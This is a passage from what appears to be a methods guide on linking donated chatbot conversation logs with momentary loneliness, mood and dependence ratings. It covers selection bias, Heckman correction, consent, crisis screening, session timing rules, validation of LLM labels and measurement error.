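Even a full export will normally lack conversations that the user deleted or held in a temporary mode that keeps them out of the history. It also covers only one account, but a person may have separate accounts for work and private life, or share an account with a partner.

Many people also use more than one company's chatbot. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76.5% of 408 people who had donated ChatGPT histories used another AI service more than once a month. Someone who uses ChatGPT for office work and Character.AI to talk about a divorce would look like a purely practical user in a ChatGPT export.

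A method that records only typed conversations would tend to miss companionship, the use that matters most for loneliness. In InVivoGPT, a language model judged that the user was treating ChatGPT as a companion in 35% of spoken exchanges, compared with 14% of the others.

Random gaps mostly add noise, but selective gaps can create a false result. Suppose a participant talks to a chatbot on 14 of 28 evenings, and their loneliness averages 50 both on evenings with a chat and on evenings without one. Before donating the log, they delete the conversations from their four worst evenings, when they rated their loneliness at 80.

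| | Evenings with a logged conversation | Evenings without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 14 evenings, average loneliness 50 | 14 evenings, average loneliness 50 |
| After the deletions | 10 evenings, average loneliness 38 | 18 evenings, average loneliness 57 |

Chatbot use now appears to be associated with a loneliness score 19 points lower, although there was actually no difference. Comparing the person only with themselves does not remove the error, because the error is in which evenings count as evenings of use.

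The best way to handle conversations that participants don't want to share is to let them remove the words but keep the time and length of each message, so researchers can still see that a conversation took place. Researchers can also ask for one export at the end of the study and another a month later. Any conversation that appears only in the first was deleted in between. Temporary chats and conversations with other companies' chatbots don't appear in these exports, so researchers may only be able to learn about them by asking participants.

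### What the Character.AI study found

The Character.AI study collected questionnaire answers from all participants but chat logs from only some, so donors can be compared with non-donors. Zhang and colleagues recruited US adults who had used Character.AI for over a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. The 1,131 participants received $4 for a ten-minute survey, and 237 of them (21%) donated conversations for another $20. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), an article about the study, reports 244 donors and describes their transcripts as complete, but the paper reports 237 and states that donors chose what to share.

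People described their use differently depending on the question. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when asked to describe their relationship with a chatbot in a few words. Among the donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship. A study that asked only for people's main reason would count most of these donors as using the chatbot for something else.

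The researchers measured well-being as the average of six ratings from 1 to 7, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support from others and a sense of belonging. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than people who used them just as intensively for other reasons (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). Well-being was also lower among people who described the chatbot as a companion and among donors with a larger share of companionship conversations, so the finding does not depend on one measure of companionship. However, loneliness is only one of the six ratings, so the result could come largely from the other five.

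The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots more intensively or were more willing to tell them personal things. These two patterns are less certain because neither was clear when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, but the researchers found no sign that this made up for having a small network.

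More intensive use in general went with higher well-being. But the intensity scale measured both time spent and attachment, including whether people were proud to say they used the chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. The link may simply reflect that contented people answer questions about their hobbies more positively.

Zhang and colleagues measured use and well-being only once, so their study cannot support the claim in Stanford's article that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. They also raise the possibility of reverse causation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users a second time about a year later, which gives better evidence of which came first.

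### Who donated

The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* compares the 237 donors with everyone else. Donors were more likely to be single, had used Character.AI for longer and were more willing to confide in chatbots. With other characteristics held constant, each additional point of well-being lowered the odds of donating by about 17%, and each additional point on the scale for intensity of chatbot use lowered them by about 43%. The supplement's text says that donors used the chatbots more intensively, but this is probably an error, because the table it cites gives a coefficient of −0.57 and the caption matches the table.

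The logs therefore under-represent the most intensive users, who are central to questions about dependence. This may have affected the results. In the full sample, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, with a coefficient of 0.27. In the model based on donors' logs, the coefficient was −0.08, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.12. That model also measured companionship differently, so who donated may not fully explain the change, but a study with only the donors' data would have missed the positive association.

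In the example study, how much it matters who donates depends on which comparison the researchers make. If donors start out lonelier than non-donors, that alone does not create a false link between one person's use and that person's changes in loneliness, but it does limit who the results apply to. The average effect among 300 donors could be close to zero even if chatbots make the heaviest users, most of whom refused to donate, considerably lonelier.

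### The Heckman correction

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for donation with a Heckman selection model, a method for data that are available only for a self-selected group. The model consists of two equations:

donation score = *a* + *b* × personal characteristics + *u*

well-being = *c* + *d* × companionship use + *e* × personal characteristics + *v*

A person donates if their donation score is above zero. The term *u* stands for unmeasured reasons to donate, such as trust in researchers, and *v* stands for unmeasured influences on well-being. If trusting people are both happier and more willing to donate, *u* and *v* are correlated, and donors will be happier than we would predict from their measured characteristics. The simplest version of the correction has three steps.

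1. Fit the first equation to everyone in the survey, donors and non-donors alike. This gives each person a predicted score, *z*, and a probability of donating.
2. Calculate for each donor λ = φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of *z*, which equals the probability of donating. If *u* follows a bell curve, λ is the average value of *u* among donors with that score.
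3. Fit the second equation to the donors, with λ as an additional variable. Its coefficient shows how strongly the unmeasured reasons for donating are related to well-being, and the estimate of *d* now takes this into account.

The value of λ is 1.75 for a donor whose probability of donating was 10%, 0.80 at 50% and 0.20 at 90%. It is higher for unlikely donors because someone who donates when people like them rarely do must have had an unusually strong reason. A donor who was almost certain to donate needed no special reason, so researchers learn little about them from the donation.

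The third step is weak if the same characteristics appear in both equations, because λ is then calculated entirely from variables already in the well-being equation. The model can separate λ from those variables only because λ follows a curve while the other terms are straight lines, and the curve is nearly straight over much of its range. Between donation probabilities of 10% and 35%, λ at the midpoint of *z* is within 1% of a straight line drawn between the two ends. The correction then depends on a slight bend whose shape comes from the assumption about bell curves. If that assumption is a little wrong, the correction can be far too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

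The model needs at least one variable that affects whether people donate but has no other connection to their well-being. Zhang and colleagues had no such variable, because everything they used to predict donation (time on the platform, gender, age and relationship status) also appears in the well-being equation. One sign of the problem is that the interval around the equation's constant term is about twelve times as wide as in the corresponding model for the full sample, while the smaller sample would explain only about a doubling. The estimate for companionship is more precise because companionship was not among the predictors of donation. But those predictors also left out intensity and willingness to confide, which the researchers' own comparison had linked to donation.

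The researchers could instead have weighted the donors, because well-being was known for all 1,131 people and only the logs were missing. They could have estimated each person's probability of donating from all the survey answers, including well-being, and given each donor a weight of one divided by that probability. A donor with a 10% probability would then count as ten people. This method does not require a special variable, but it assumes that people with the same survey answers were equally likely to donate whatever their logs contained. Among people with the same answers, those with embarrassing logs may have been less likely to donate, which would violate the assumption.

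### Paying people to donate

Researchers can create the missing variable by randomly varying the payment they offer for logs. In the example study, after the last questionnaire, they could offer a random half of the participants $10 for their logs and the other half $40. A random payment is unrelated to personality or circumstances, and this one would come too late to change the loneliness ratings. If the larger offer raised donation from 25% to 45%, two donors who differed only in the payment offered would have λ values of 1.27 and 0.88, and the model would no longer depend on a slight bend in a curve.

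This works only if money changes people's decisions. In *Determinants of willingness to donate data from social media platforms*, Kmetty, Stefkovics and colleagues (2025) asked people in Hungary and the United States to respond to hypothetical requests for their social media data. Higher payments increased willingness in both countries, but the other features of the request did not have consistent effects. People may respond differently to a real request for their chatbot conversations, so a small pilot should come first.

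Clearer explanations and more control over data may not persuade more people to share their chat logs. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, had 205 Swiss residents ask a chatbot about upcoming ballots, then asked them to donate the conversation to help train a public AI model. The study randomly selected some participants to see a simple label explaining how their data would be used, and some to have the option of limiting that use. Neither had a detectable effect on donation, perhaps because 91.7% of participants donated anyway. Those who could set limits often did, which is a good reason to offer the choice even if it does not attract more donors.

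That very high rate is a poor guide for the example study, because the Swiss participants shared a short conversation that they had just held for research, on a subject that was not very intimate. Of the 2,884 ChatGPT users eligible for the study that supplied Sehgal and colleagues' data, 767 (27%) completed it and donated their histories. At the Character.AI study's rate of 21%, researchers would need about 1,430 people to finish the questionnaires to obtain 300 logs.

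### When to ask for the logs

Asking at the beginning and enrolling only people who agree would be much cheaper, but participants who know someone will read their messages may avoid embarrassing subjects, switch to a temporary chat or stop using the chatbot for personal matters. Karnam and colleagues call this the observer effect and give it as a reason for collecting past conversations. In the example study, the observer effect could hide the use the researchers want to measure. It might even change the outcome, if someone who normally talks to a chatbot on bad evenings stops for four weeks.

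If researchers ask for the logs only after the questionnaires have ended, participants will have written their messages without expecting anyone to collect them. Being in the study may still affect them, because answering five questionnaires a day may make people think more about their mood or habits. Exported logs also cover the weeks before the study, so researchers can check whether chatbot use changed. If people used the chatbot about as much in the four weeks before enrolment as in the four weeks after, the study probably did not change their use much.

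Another advantage of asking late is that people who refuse to donate will already have given four weeks of loneliness ratings, so researchers can see whether they were lonelier than the donors or had more changeable moods. If researchers asked at the start, they would know little or nothing about the people who refused.

Researchers who ask for chat logs late in a study must not mislead participants. The first consent form can say that the researchers may later ask for records of the participant's use of technology, and that refusing will not affect payment for the questionnaires. A second form can then explain what the log contains. Sehgal and colleagues faced a similar problem when they asked earlier donors for records of their work on Prolific. Their form said that they might "connect your responses to prior research records", but did not name the ChatGPT histories. Their ethics board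 approved this, but researchers should tell people plainly, before they decide whether to share months of private conversations, that those conversations will be matched with their mood ratings.

If the researchers cannot afford 1,430 participants, they could ask everyone except a randomly chosen group about donating logs at the start, and ask that group only at the end. Comparing the two groups' chatbot use during the study would show how much the early request changed behaviour, if enough people in both groups donated.

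### Consent, redaction and other people

The Aura studies did not obtain separate consent from the young people or their parents. Parents had accepted terms saying that the company might use de-identified, aggregated data for research. An ethics board waived further consent because the research posed minimal risk, would not harm participants' rights, used de-identified data and could not practicably be done without the waiver. The waiver let researchers study thousands of children who might never have volunteered. But some of these children had typed sexual role-play or accounts of their distress, and a parent's acceptance of an app's terms is weak evidence that the child would have agreed. Researchers who collect momentary self-reports have less need for such a waiver, because they have to contact participants anyway.

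Software on the participant's own device can remove some personal details before the researchers receive anything. The script used for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* removed names and email addresses, and the Character.AI extension let people review their conversations before sharing them. Removing names does not make a log anonymous, because a message about a sister who runs the only bakery in a named village still identifies her.

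Chat logs can include information about people who have not agreed to share it, such as a participant's sister. Karnam and colleagues found information about family or friends in 12.8% of exchanges, and health information, some of which may have concerned other people, in 11.7%. Asking everyone mentioned for permission would be impossible, and would reveal what the participant had said about them. Researchers can limit the harm by restricting access to the text, setting a date for deleting it and never publishing it word for word. Zhang and colleagues paraphrased their examples, and the keystroke study used invented ones. Karnam and colleagues promised to delete their data within three years of the project's end.

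A stricter method is to analyse the conversations on the participant's device and upload only the time, length and category of each message. This might be enough for the example study. But researchers could not correct a faulty classification later or try a different one, so they would first need to test the software on a small set of full conversations.

Using a language model to classify the logs can also mean sending them to another company. Karnam and colleagues used one of OpenAI's models, reasoning that OpenAI already had the conversations, and chose an account type that kept the data out of training. Zhang and colleagues processed the original conversations with a model on their own server and sent only summaries to an OpenAI model. A consent form should name any company that will receive the text.

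### When a log reveals a crisis

Researchers who collect intimate conversations should expect to find people in danger. Among the Character.AI conversations in which donors disclosed the most sensitive information, 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts, and others mentioned abuse or addiction. Before collecting any logs, the team needs to decide who will look for such messages, how soon, and how to respond.

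Collecting logs at the end of a study helps to prevent the observer effect, but it makes it harder to respond to participants at risk. In a four-week study, a message about suicide may already be a month old when researchers receive it, and an export can contain messages from years before. Researchers should therefore tell participants in the consent form that nobody is watching the conversations as they happen, and give everyone the details of a crisis service at the start. Once the logs arrive, the team can screen the most recent messages within a day or two and leave the older ones for the main analysis.

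Automatic screening will produce many false alarms, especially on a service where people write fiction. Suppose six of the 300 participants are at real and current risk, and the software detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It would flag about five people who need help and fifteen who don't. Someone with clinical training should read the flagged passages before anyone contacts the participant. An unexpected call about a role-play scene could be distressing, and would show the participant how closely strangers had read their messages.

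The team must also be able to reach the person. The Aura researchers worked with de-identified records, so they could not simply phone a child whose messages worried them. The example study could keep contact details in a separate file, linked to the logs by a code, and let only one or two people open it in an emergency. The consent form should explain when they would open the file and when they would tell someone else, such as a doctor or the emergency services. If participants include children, researchers may also have a legal duty to report suspected abuse, and the rules vary by place.

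## Turning logs into measures of chatbot use

A donated log is a list of timestamped messages. For each loneliness rating, the example study needs the minutes of personal conversation with the chatbot since the previous survey prompt. To calculate this, researchers have to decide when a conversation was going on and what it was about, and they can get either wrong.

### From timestamps to minutes

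ChatGPT's export gives every conversation an identifier, but one conversation can include several separate periods of use because people return to old threads. In Karnam and colleagues' data, conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 198.7 hours, so a few threads that stayed open for weeks or months may account for much of the average.

A gap rule avoids this problem by ending a session when the time between messages exceeds a chosen limit. The next message starts a new session, and each session lasts from its first message to its last. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, set the limit at 30 minutes, which is common in research on digital records. Other limits are just as defensible, and the choice can change the total considerably. Suppose Ben sends messages at 18:40, 18:44, 18:50, 19:12, 19:15,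 20:05 and 20:08 one evening, and rates his loneliness at 19:00 and 22:00.

| | 10-minute rule | 30-minute rule |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 7 | 7 |
| Sessions | 3 | 2 |
| Total minutes | 16 | 38 |
| Minutes before the 19:00 rating | 10 | 20 |
| Minutes between the two ratings | 6 | 18 |

The longer limit more than doubles Ben's measured use. That higher total is closer to the truth if he spent the 22 minutes after 18:50 reading the reply, but not if he was cooking dinner, and the log doesn't show which he did.

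Phang and colleagues used a much stricter rule to estimate time spent in a trial of ChatGPT. They counted the time between messages if the next one came within a minute, and 15 seconds otherwise. This rule gives about three minutes for Ben if it is applied to both his messages and the replies, and each reply arrives after ten seconds. The researchers checked the rule against spoken conversations of known length and found that it tended to underestimate the time. It also leaves out most of the time someone spends composing a long message.

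Counting messages doesn't require guessing about silences. But typed messages often contain several questions, while people who speak ask them one at a time, so a count makes spoken use look heavier. The example study could use minutes as its main measure and repeat the analysis with message counts. It would also need to add a small amount of time to sessions with only one message, which would otherwise last zero minutes.

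### Adding up use before each rating

In Ben's table, the 30-minute rule counts the ten minutes from 18:50 to 19:00 as use only because he wrote again at 19:12. If he came back because he felt lonely at 19:00, his loneliness increased the use recorded before the rating. The analysis would then show use predicting loneliness, even though the loneliness came first.

To prevent this, researchers can calculate the use before each rating from only the messages Ben had sent by then. Both rules now give 10 minutes before 19:00 and 6 minutes afterwards. The cutoff should be the time Ben starts answering the questionnaire, which may be some time after the prompt arrives.

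The periods between prompts also vary in length. Twenty minutes of chatting takes up a larger share of a 90-minute gap than of a four-hour gap, so the analysis should either adjust for the length of the gap or count use over a fixed number of hours. The overnight gap needs separate treatment. Otherwise, the morning rating would be matched to ten hours of possible use, including any conversation at 01:30.

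Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, counted conversations between 23:00 and 04:59 local time as night-time use. Voncken converted every message's timestamp to Amsterdam time, which works for people who live there but would record a message sent at 18:00 in New York as sent at midnight. The app that sends the self-report prompts can record each participant's time zone, including when they travel.

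### Labelling what people talk about

Chat logs can contain hundreds of thousands of messages, too many to read by hand, so researchers now use language models to sort them. They send the model a definition of each category with a piece of text, and the model returns a label. Sehgal and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to assign each conversation to one of 40 topics and to mark whether it involved loneliness, a relationship problem or a request for advice. For some conversations, the model also rated disclosure from 1 (nothing personal) to 5 (such as a diagnosis or a deep personal struggle). The model received only the user's messages, and at most 1,500 characters of them when it assigned a topic. If the cut kept the beginning, a conversation that started with a spreadsheet could be labeled as office work even if the user later discussed a divorce.

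Phang and colleagues built 25 yes-or-no classifiers for emotional content. Five broad ones checked the whole conversation for themes such as loneliness or dependence. Twenty narrower ones checked for things like affectionate language or a preference for the chatbot over people, and ran only if a related broad classifier had flagged the conversation. This saved a lot of computing, but the narrow classifiers never ran on conversations that the broad ones missed. The researchers also instructed the model to ignore any fiction the user was writing.

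Labelling whole conversations makes long ones look more emotional. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and one flagged message is enough to label a conversation emotional, then 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message conversations will be wrongly labelled. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would appear more emotional even if they wrote about the same things as other users. When Phang and colleagues corrected for length, the heaviest users scored relatively lower, but the general pattern remained. The example study should label individual messages regardless, because a thread can change subject between two ratings.

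Measures of chatbot use depend as much on how the categories are defined as on the model that sorts the messages. The economist David Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) how a team had used a model to sort nearly a million ChatGPT messages. By June 2025, nearly three-quarters were personal, meaning unrelated to work, which includes asking which kettle to buy. Anthropic's figure of 2.9% for Claude, by contrast, counted only emotional or very personal conversations. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) uses simulated data to show that an incomplete definition biases the results even when the model applies it almost without error. If the definition of companionship leaves out role-play with a favourite character, a more accurate model will still miss those conversations.

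### Checking the labels against human coders

Researchers usually check the model by having people label a sample of the same messages and measuring how often the two sets of labels agree. Simple agreement is misleading for rare categories. Suppose human coders find companionship in 30 of 1,000 messages. The model also flags 30, but only 15 of them are messages the coders chose. The labels agree on 970 messages, or 97%, even though the model missed half of the companionship messages.

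Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here both label 3% of messages "companionship", so by chance they would agree on 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.2%. Kappa is (0.970 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analyzed 185 reports, found a kappa of 0.59 for 82.7% agreement on whether someone used a chatbot intensively, and almost the same kappa, 0.58, for 76.8% agreement on another item.

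Sehgal and colleagues reached 0.76 in their study of AI use in paid online research, where a model judged whether workers had used ChatGPT to help with a task. They checked the model on 100 submissions. A random sample of 100 messages would be too small for companionship, because at a rate of 3% it would contain about three examples. Coders should therefore see extra messages that the model flagged, and the analysis can then weight the sample to restore the true proportions. Two people should also code the same messages independently. If they can't agree on what counts as companionship, a low kappa for the model is only weak evidence that the model is at fault.

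The human labels can also correct the final result. If the model labels 5% of all messages as companionship, but its rate in the human-coded sample is one percentage point higher than the coders' rate, the corrected figure is 4%. Statistical methods such as design-based supervised learning extend this idea to regression slopes. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), that method works no matter how biased the model is, as long as every message had a known, nonzero chance of going to a human coder. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts code 5% to 10% of the texts. In the example study, that could mean strangers reading thousands of private messages, so the consent form has to allow for it.

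Some software packages correct label errors only in the outcome, but in the example study the label describes the predictor. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists a package called pspa that corrects errors in both. Researchers should also save the model's probability for each label where they can, rather than only the most likely label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this can make the corrected estimates more precise.

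### Joining labels to questionnaires

OpenAI was early to use this approach on a large scale. Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without any person reading them. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. A pop-up survey of both groups received 4,076 responses.

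Only about 400 people had both answered the survey and held enough conversations in English for the comparison. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations with emotional content. Among power users as a whole, most rarely or never set off most of the classifiers, but a few did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this small group.

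The link with the survey is some evidence that the labels capture something real, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison with human coders would be. The researchers tested each classifier only on a small set of internal examples, and OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledges that the classifiers may miss important nuances. The survey, given only once, asked people how they saw ChatGPT, including whether they would be upset to lose access to it, but did not ask how lonely they were.

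Phang and colleagues tracked power users over time and found that emotional content mostly stayed level or fell. But people entered this group on a day of unusually heavy use, and people selected at a peak often decline afterwards whatever the chatbot does.

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues measured symptoms with a standard depression questionnaire, the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about thoughts of death or self-harm. In spring 2026 they recruited ChatGPT users in the United States, Britain and Canada through Prolific. The final sample was 766 people who completed the questionnaire and together donated 187,093 conversations. The researchers compared the 195 people who scored 10 or more with the 571 who scored less.

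| | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Median conversations per person | 106 | 101 |
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations involving loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations between 23:00 and 04:59 | 9.7% | 14.2% |

People with more symptoms did not have more conversations, but more of their conversations took place at night. They also used words such as "I" and "me" more often, about 31 times per 1,000 words compared with 25. These differences, which a study of total use alone would have missed, remained after adjustment for characteristics such as age, gender and how much people used ChatGPT.

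Some of the night-time difference may come from the questionnaire itself, which includes trouble sleeping as one of its eight symptoms. Sehgal and colleagues name insomnia and shift work among the possible explanations. They also describe their labels as exploratory and unvalidated, so the percentages are less certain than the counts and times.

The questionnaire covered two weeks, but half of the participants had been active for 13 months or more. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only the last 14 days of conversations. The gap in loneliness remained (0.9% against 3.2%), but the difference in "I" and "me" was no longer clear. Among people who had used ChatGPT in that fortnight, the median was seven conversations, so a single one could change a person's share by 14 percentage points. The study also measured each person's symptoms only once.

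Sehgal and colleagues also tested how well language alone could identify people with more symptoms. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.591, which means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the model would give the higher score to the one with more symptoms 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At its standard setting, the model flagged 49% of the people with scores of 10 or more, and 34% of those it flagged were in that group. In this sample, that is about 95 people correctly flagged, 100 missed and 184 flagged by mistake. The researchers conclude that this is too weak for screening, and warn against treating private chat histories as clinical data.

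### Why the log should not also measure mood

If a log can't reliably identify who is depressed, it is a poor substitute for asking people how they feel. Inferring feelings from logs can also produce misleading correlations. If someone writes that they can't bear another evening alone, one model might label the message as companionship and another might give it a high loneliness score. Companionship and loneliness would then be correlated because both measures came from the same sentence.

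*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the general formula for what happens when a model's estimate replaces a measured outcome:

observed slope = true slope + Cov(use, error) / Var(use)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the model's errors tend to be higher at times of more use. Suppose the model scores loneliness 5 points too high in companionship conversations and 5 points too low in practical ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the errors average zero and the model looks unbiased, but it adds a false difference of 10 points between them. A larger sample would make researchers more confident in this difference without correcting it.

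Researchers should therefore measure loneliness with the momentary self-reports. Some circularity can remain, however, if the measure of chatbot use also depends on users' feelings. One of Phang and colleagues' classifiers detects whether the user wants companionship or is trying to relieve loneliness. Minutes with that label would correlate with high loneliness ratings partly because loneliness is one of the criteria for the label. It is better to define the category by what the person is doing, such as talking about their day or their relationships, regardless of their mood.

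### What measurement error does to the result

Even without circularity, estimated minutes will differ from real ones. If the errors are random, meaning that they are unrelated to true use, loneliness or anything else in the analysis, they weaken the slope by a predictable amount:

observed slope = true slope × reliability

reliability = variance of true use / (variance of true use + variance of error)

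When a study compares each person with themselves, reliability depends on the true variance and error variance within a person, and it can be much lower than the usual figure. Suppose true use has a variance of 900 between people and 100 within them, and the error has a variance of 100. Across all readings, reliability is 1,000 / 1,100, or 0.91, which most researchers would be happy with. Within a person, it is 100 / 200, or 0.5. The log is therefore good for distinguishing between people but much worse for distinguishing one person's heavy evenings from their light ones.

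If measured minutes of chatbot use have a reliability of 0.5, a true effect of 0.10 points of loneliness per minute appears as 0.05. Measurement errors in use halve the slope, but they also spread out the measured minutes, which makes the slope easier to estimate, so the study needs roughly twice the sample it would need without errors. If the loneliness ratings are equally unreliable, a true within-person correlation of 0.10 shrinks to 0.05, and the study needs about four times the error-free sample.

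Labeling errors have the same effect. In the earlier example, where kappa was 0.48, half of the messages the model flagged as companionship were not. If each message stood for one occasion, a true difference of 10 points in loneliness between occasions with and without companionship would appear as 4.8 points.

Researchers can estimate reliability by recording actual use in a small group, for example with an app that logs when the chatbot is on screen. If the errors are random, the within-person slope from regressing actual minutes on estimated minutes equals the reliability.

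Errors in these measures are often not random. A rule that records only half of everyone's minutes makes the effect of each minute look twice as large, so a strict rule like Phang and colleagues' could exaggerate an effect. Errors that depend on mood can create a false effect or reverse the direction of a real one. This can happen if conversations from bad evenings are deleted, and it could also happen if a model detects companionship more easily when the user sounds sad. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that when errors are related to the variables in the study, the result also depends on which language model did the labelling. Running the analysis again with a second model is a simple test, although both models may make the same mistake. The human coders should also check whether the first model makes more errors on messages sent before high loneliness ratings than on those sent before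 low ones.

### What people report and what their logs show

This work is necessary because people probably can't say accurately how much they use a chatbot. They mostly can't for phones and other media, and the more limited evidence on chatbots suggests the same.

Voncken compared survey answers from 24 people with the ChatGPT logs of 24 donors, mostly recruited through a software company's intranet and Instagram. The survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the logs showed, but similar minutes per session. The descriptions of use differed more. The survey group was 54 percentage points more likely to describe typical messages as paragraphs, while one-line messages were much more common in the logs. The logs also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey. But Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their own log, so some of these gaps may come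 from differences between the two groups. Similar averages also don't show that individuals were accurate, since overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

People may overlook small, quick uses. In an experiment described in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. This result concerns prediction rather than memory, but such a minor request is probably easy to forget too.

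The study of paid online research found a wide gap between self-reports and logs over a longer period. The researchers surveyed 2,500 workers and asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used AI to help with a task on Prolific, and 11% said yes. The rest answered an indirect question that hid individual answers. This gave an estimate of 14%, so embarrassment probably explains little of the low figure. Among 408 weekly ChatGPT users whose logs the researchers could check, 68% had used AI on a Prolific task at least once. Only about 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT every week, but even if none of the others had ever used AI on a task, the 68% rate would imply about 43% overall. Some workers may have forgotten a single use from years before.

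Studies that link the two measures for the same people are more informative. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes one that compared people's estimates of their AI use with their web browsing records and found a moderate correlation. Some of the disagreement may arise because browsing records miss conversations in phone apps. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people donated their logs, and those who said they used AI for advice every day sent a larger share of messages asking for judgements or decisions. People may therefore be better at reporting what kind of user they are than how many minutes they spent. Researchers could not learn from either answer which evenings people used AI.

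## Asking about loneliness, mood and dependence several times a day

Chat logs show when people used a chatbot, and momentary self-reports have to measure how they felt, both after conversations and at other times. The example study prompts participants five times a day for 28 days. Each questionnaire must be short enough that people keep answering it, but accurate enough to distinguish a person's bad evenings from their good ones.

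### Loneliness and mood

Surveys usually measure loneliness with several indirect questions, such as how often a person lacks companionship, while momentary studies tend to use direct ones. *Ecological Momentary Assessment to Measure Social Connectedness in Older Adults* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 studies and found that researchers measured each aspect of social connection, including loneliness, with only one or two questions.

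Researchers can't easily tell how reliable a single question is. They normally estimate within-person reliability, the share of the variation in one person's ratings that is not error, by asking several similar questions at once and checking whether the answers rise and fall together. Mund, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*, estimated reliabilities above 0.70 for three single questions, but these were about loneliness in general, so the estimates apply to differences between people.

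A three-question scale gives an indirect answer. In *The role of loneliness and negative schemas in the moment-to-moment dynamics*, participants rated statements such as "I lack companionship right now" from 1 to 7. The scale had a reliability of 0.98 between people and 0.86 within them. If the three questions are equally good, the standard formula for shortening a scale gives the within-person reliability of one of them:

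0.86 / (3 − 2 × 0.86) = 0.67

About a third of the variation in a single rating would then be error, which weakens correlations with chatbot use. The true share may be higher, because a hurried person can make the same slip on three questions in a row, which would count as agreement in the formula. The example study could include one loneliness question in every prompt and add the other two to one random prompt a day, which would be enough to estimate the reliability in its own sample.

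Measuring mood takes more than one question, because a person can feel tense and cheerful at the same time. *Changes in adolescents' daily-life solitary experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic* used four questions for pleasant feelings and seven for unpleasant ones. Within-person reliability was 0.77 to 0.82 for the pleasant feelings and 0.70 to 0.78 for the unpleasant ones. The longer scale was no more reliable, probably because irritation, anxiety and sadness do not always rise and fall together. Four questions, on feeling cheerful, relaxed, sad and anxious, should be enough for the example study.

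Questions about how people feel "right now" are easier to match to a chat log than questions about the time since the last questionnaire. A participant who reports feeling lonely since the last questionnaire may mean the hour before they opened the chatbot. But a "right now" question misses a bad hour between two questionnaires. Each questionnaire should also ask whether the person is with others or in touch with them, because the log doesn't show this. That question should come after the loneliness rating, since people who have just reported being alone may rate themselves as lonelier.

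### Dependence

Researchers don't agree on what dependence on a chatbot is, which makes it harder to ask about. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers used the term for compulsive use, letting AI do one's thinking and emotional attachment. Some questionnaires mix all three. One included "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and an item about preferring ChatGPT for finding information, which may only mean that people find it useful. Researchers adapted many of the scales from questionnaires about social media, smartphones or computers, and in one study they took seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

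Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, argues that frequent use, reliance and attachment should not count as dependence unless people have lost some control over their use or it is harming them. By this rule, we can't tell whether Ben is dependent from his hour a day. Researchers studying how hard people find it to go without the chatbot should therefore choose a scale that focuses on loss of control, and measure attachment separately if it matters.

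These scales measure a person's habits in general. A good scale for ranking people gives nearly the same score a fortnight later, but that stability is unhelpful for detecting change over four weeks. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a 2026 review, reports that people's answers within common scales are consistent with each other (0.87 to 0.92 on the usual index), but that researchers need more evidence of whether scores respond to change. Yan compared ten instruments and recorded evidence of stability over time for only three, though some of the gaps may reflect what the review extracted. If dependence scores stay level during a study, researchers won't know whether dependence stayed the same or the scale wasn't sensitive enough to detect a change.

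The example study could use a full scale at the start and end, and use the prompts to ask only about things that can vary within a day.

| What the study measures | Question | When |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | How lonely do you feel right now? (0 to 100) | Every prompt |
| Mood | How cheerful, relaxed, sad and anxious do you feel right now? | Every prompt |
| Company | Are you with other people, or in touch with them? | Every prompt |
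| Urge to use | How much do you want to open a chatbot right now? | A random half of prompts |
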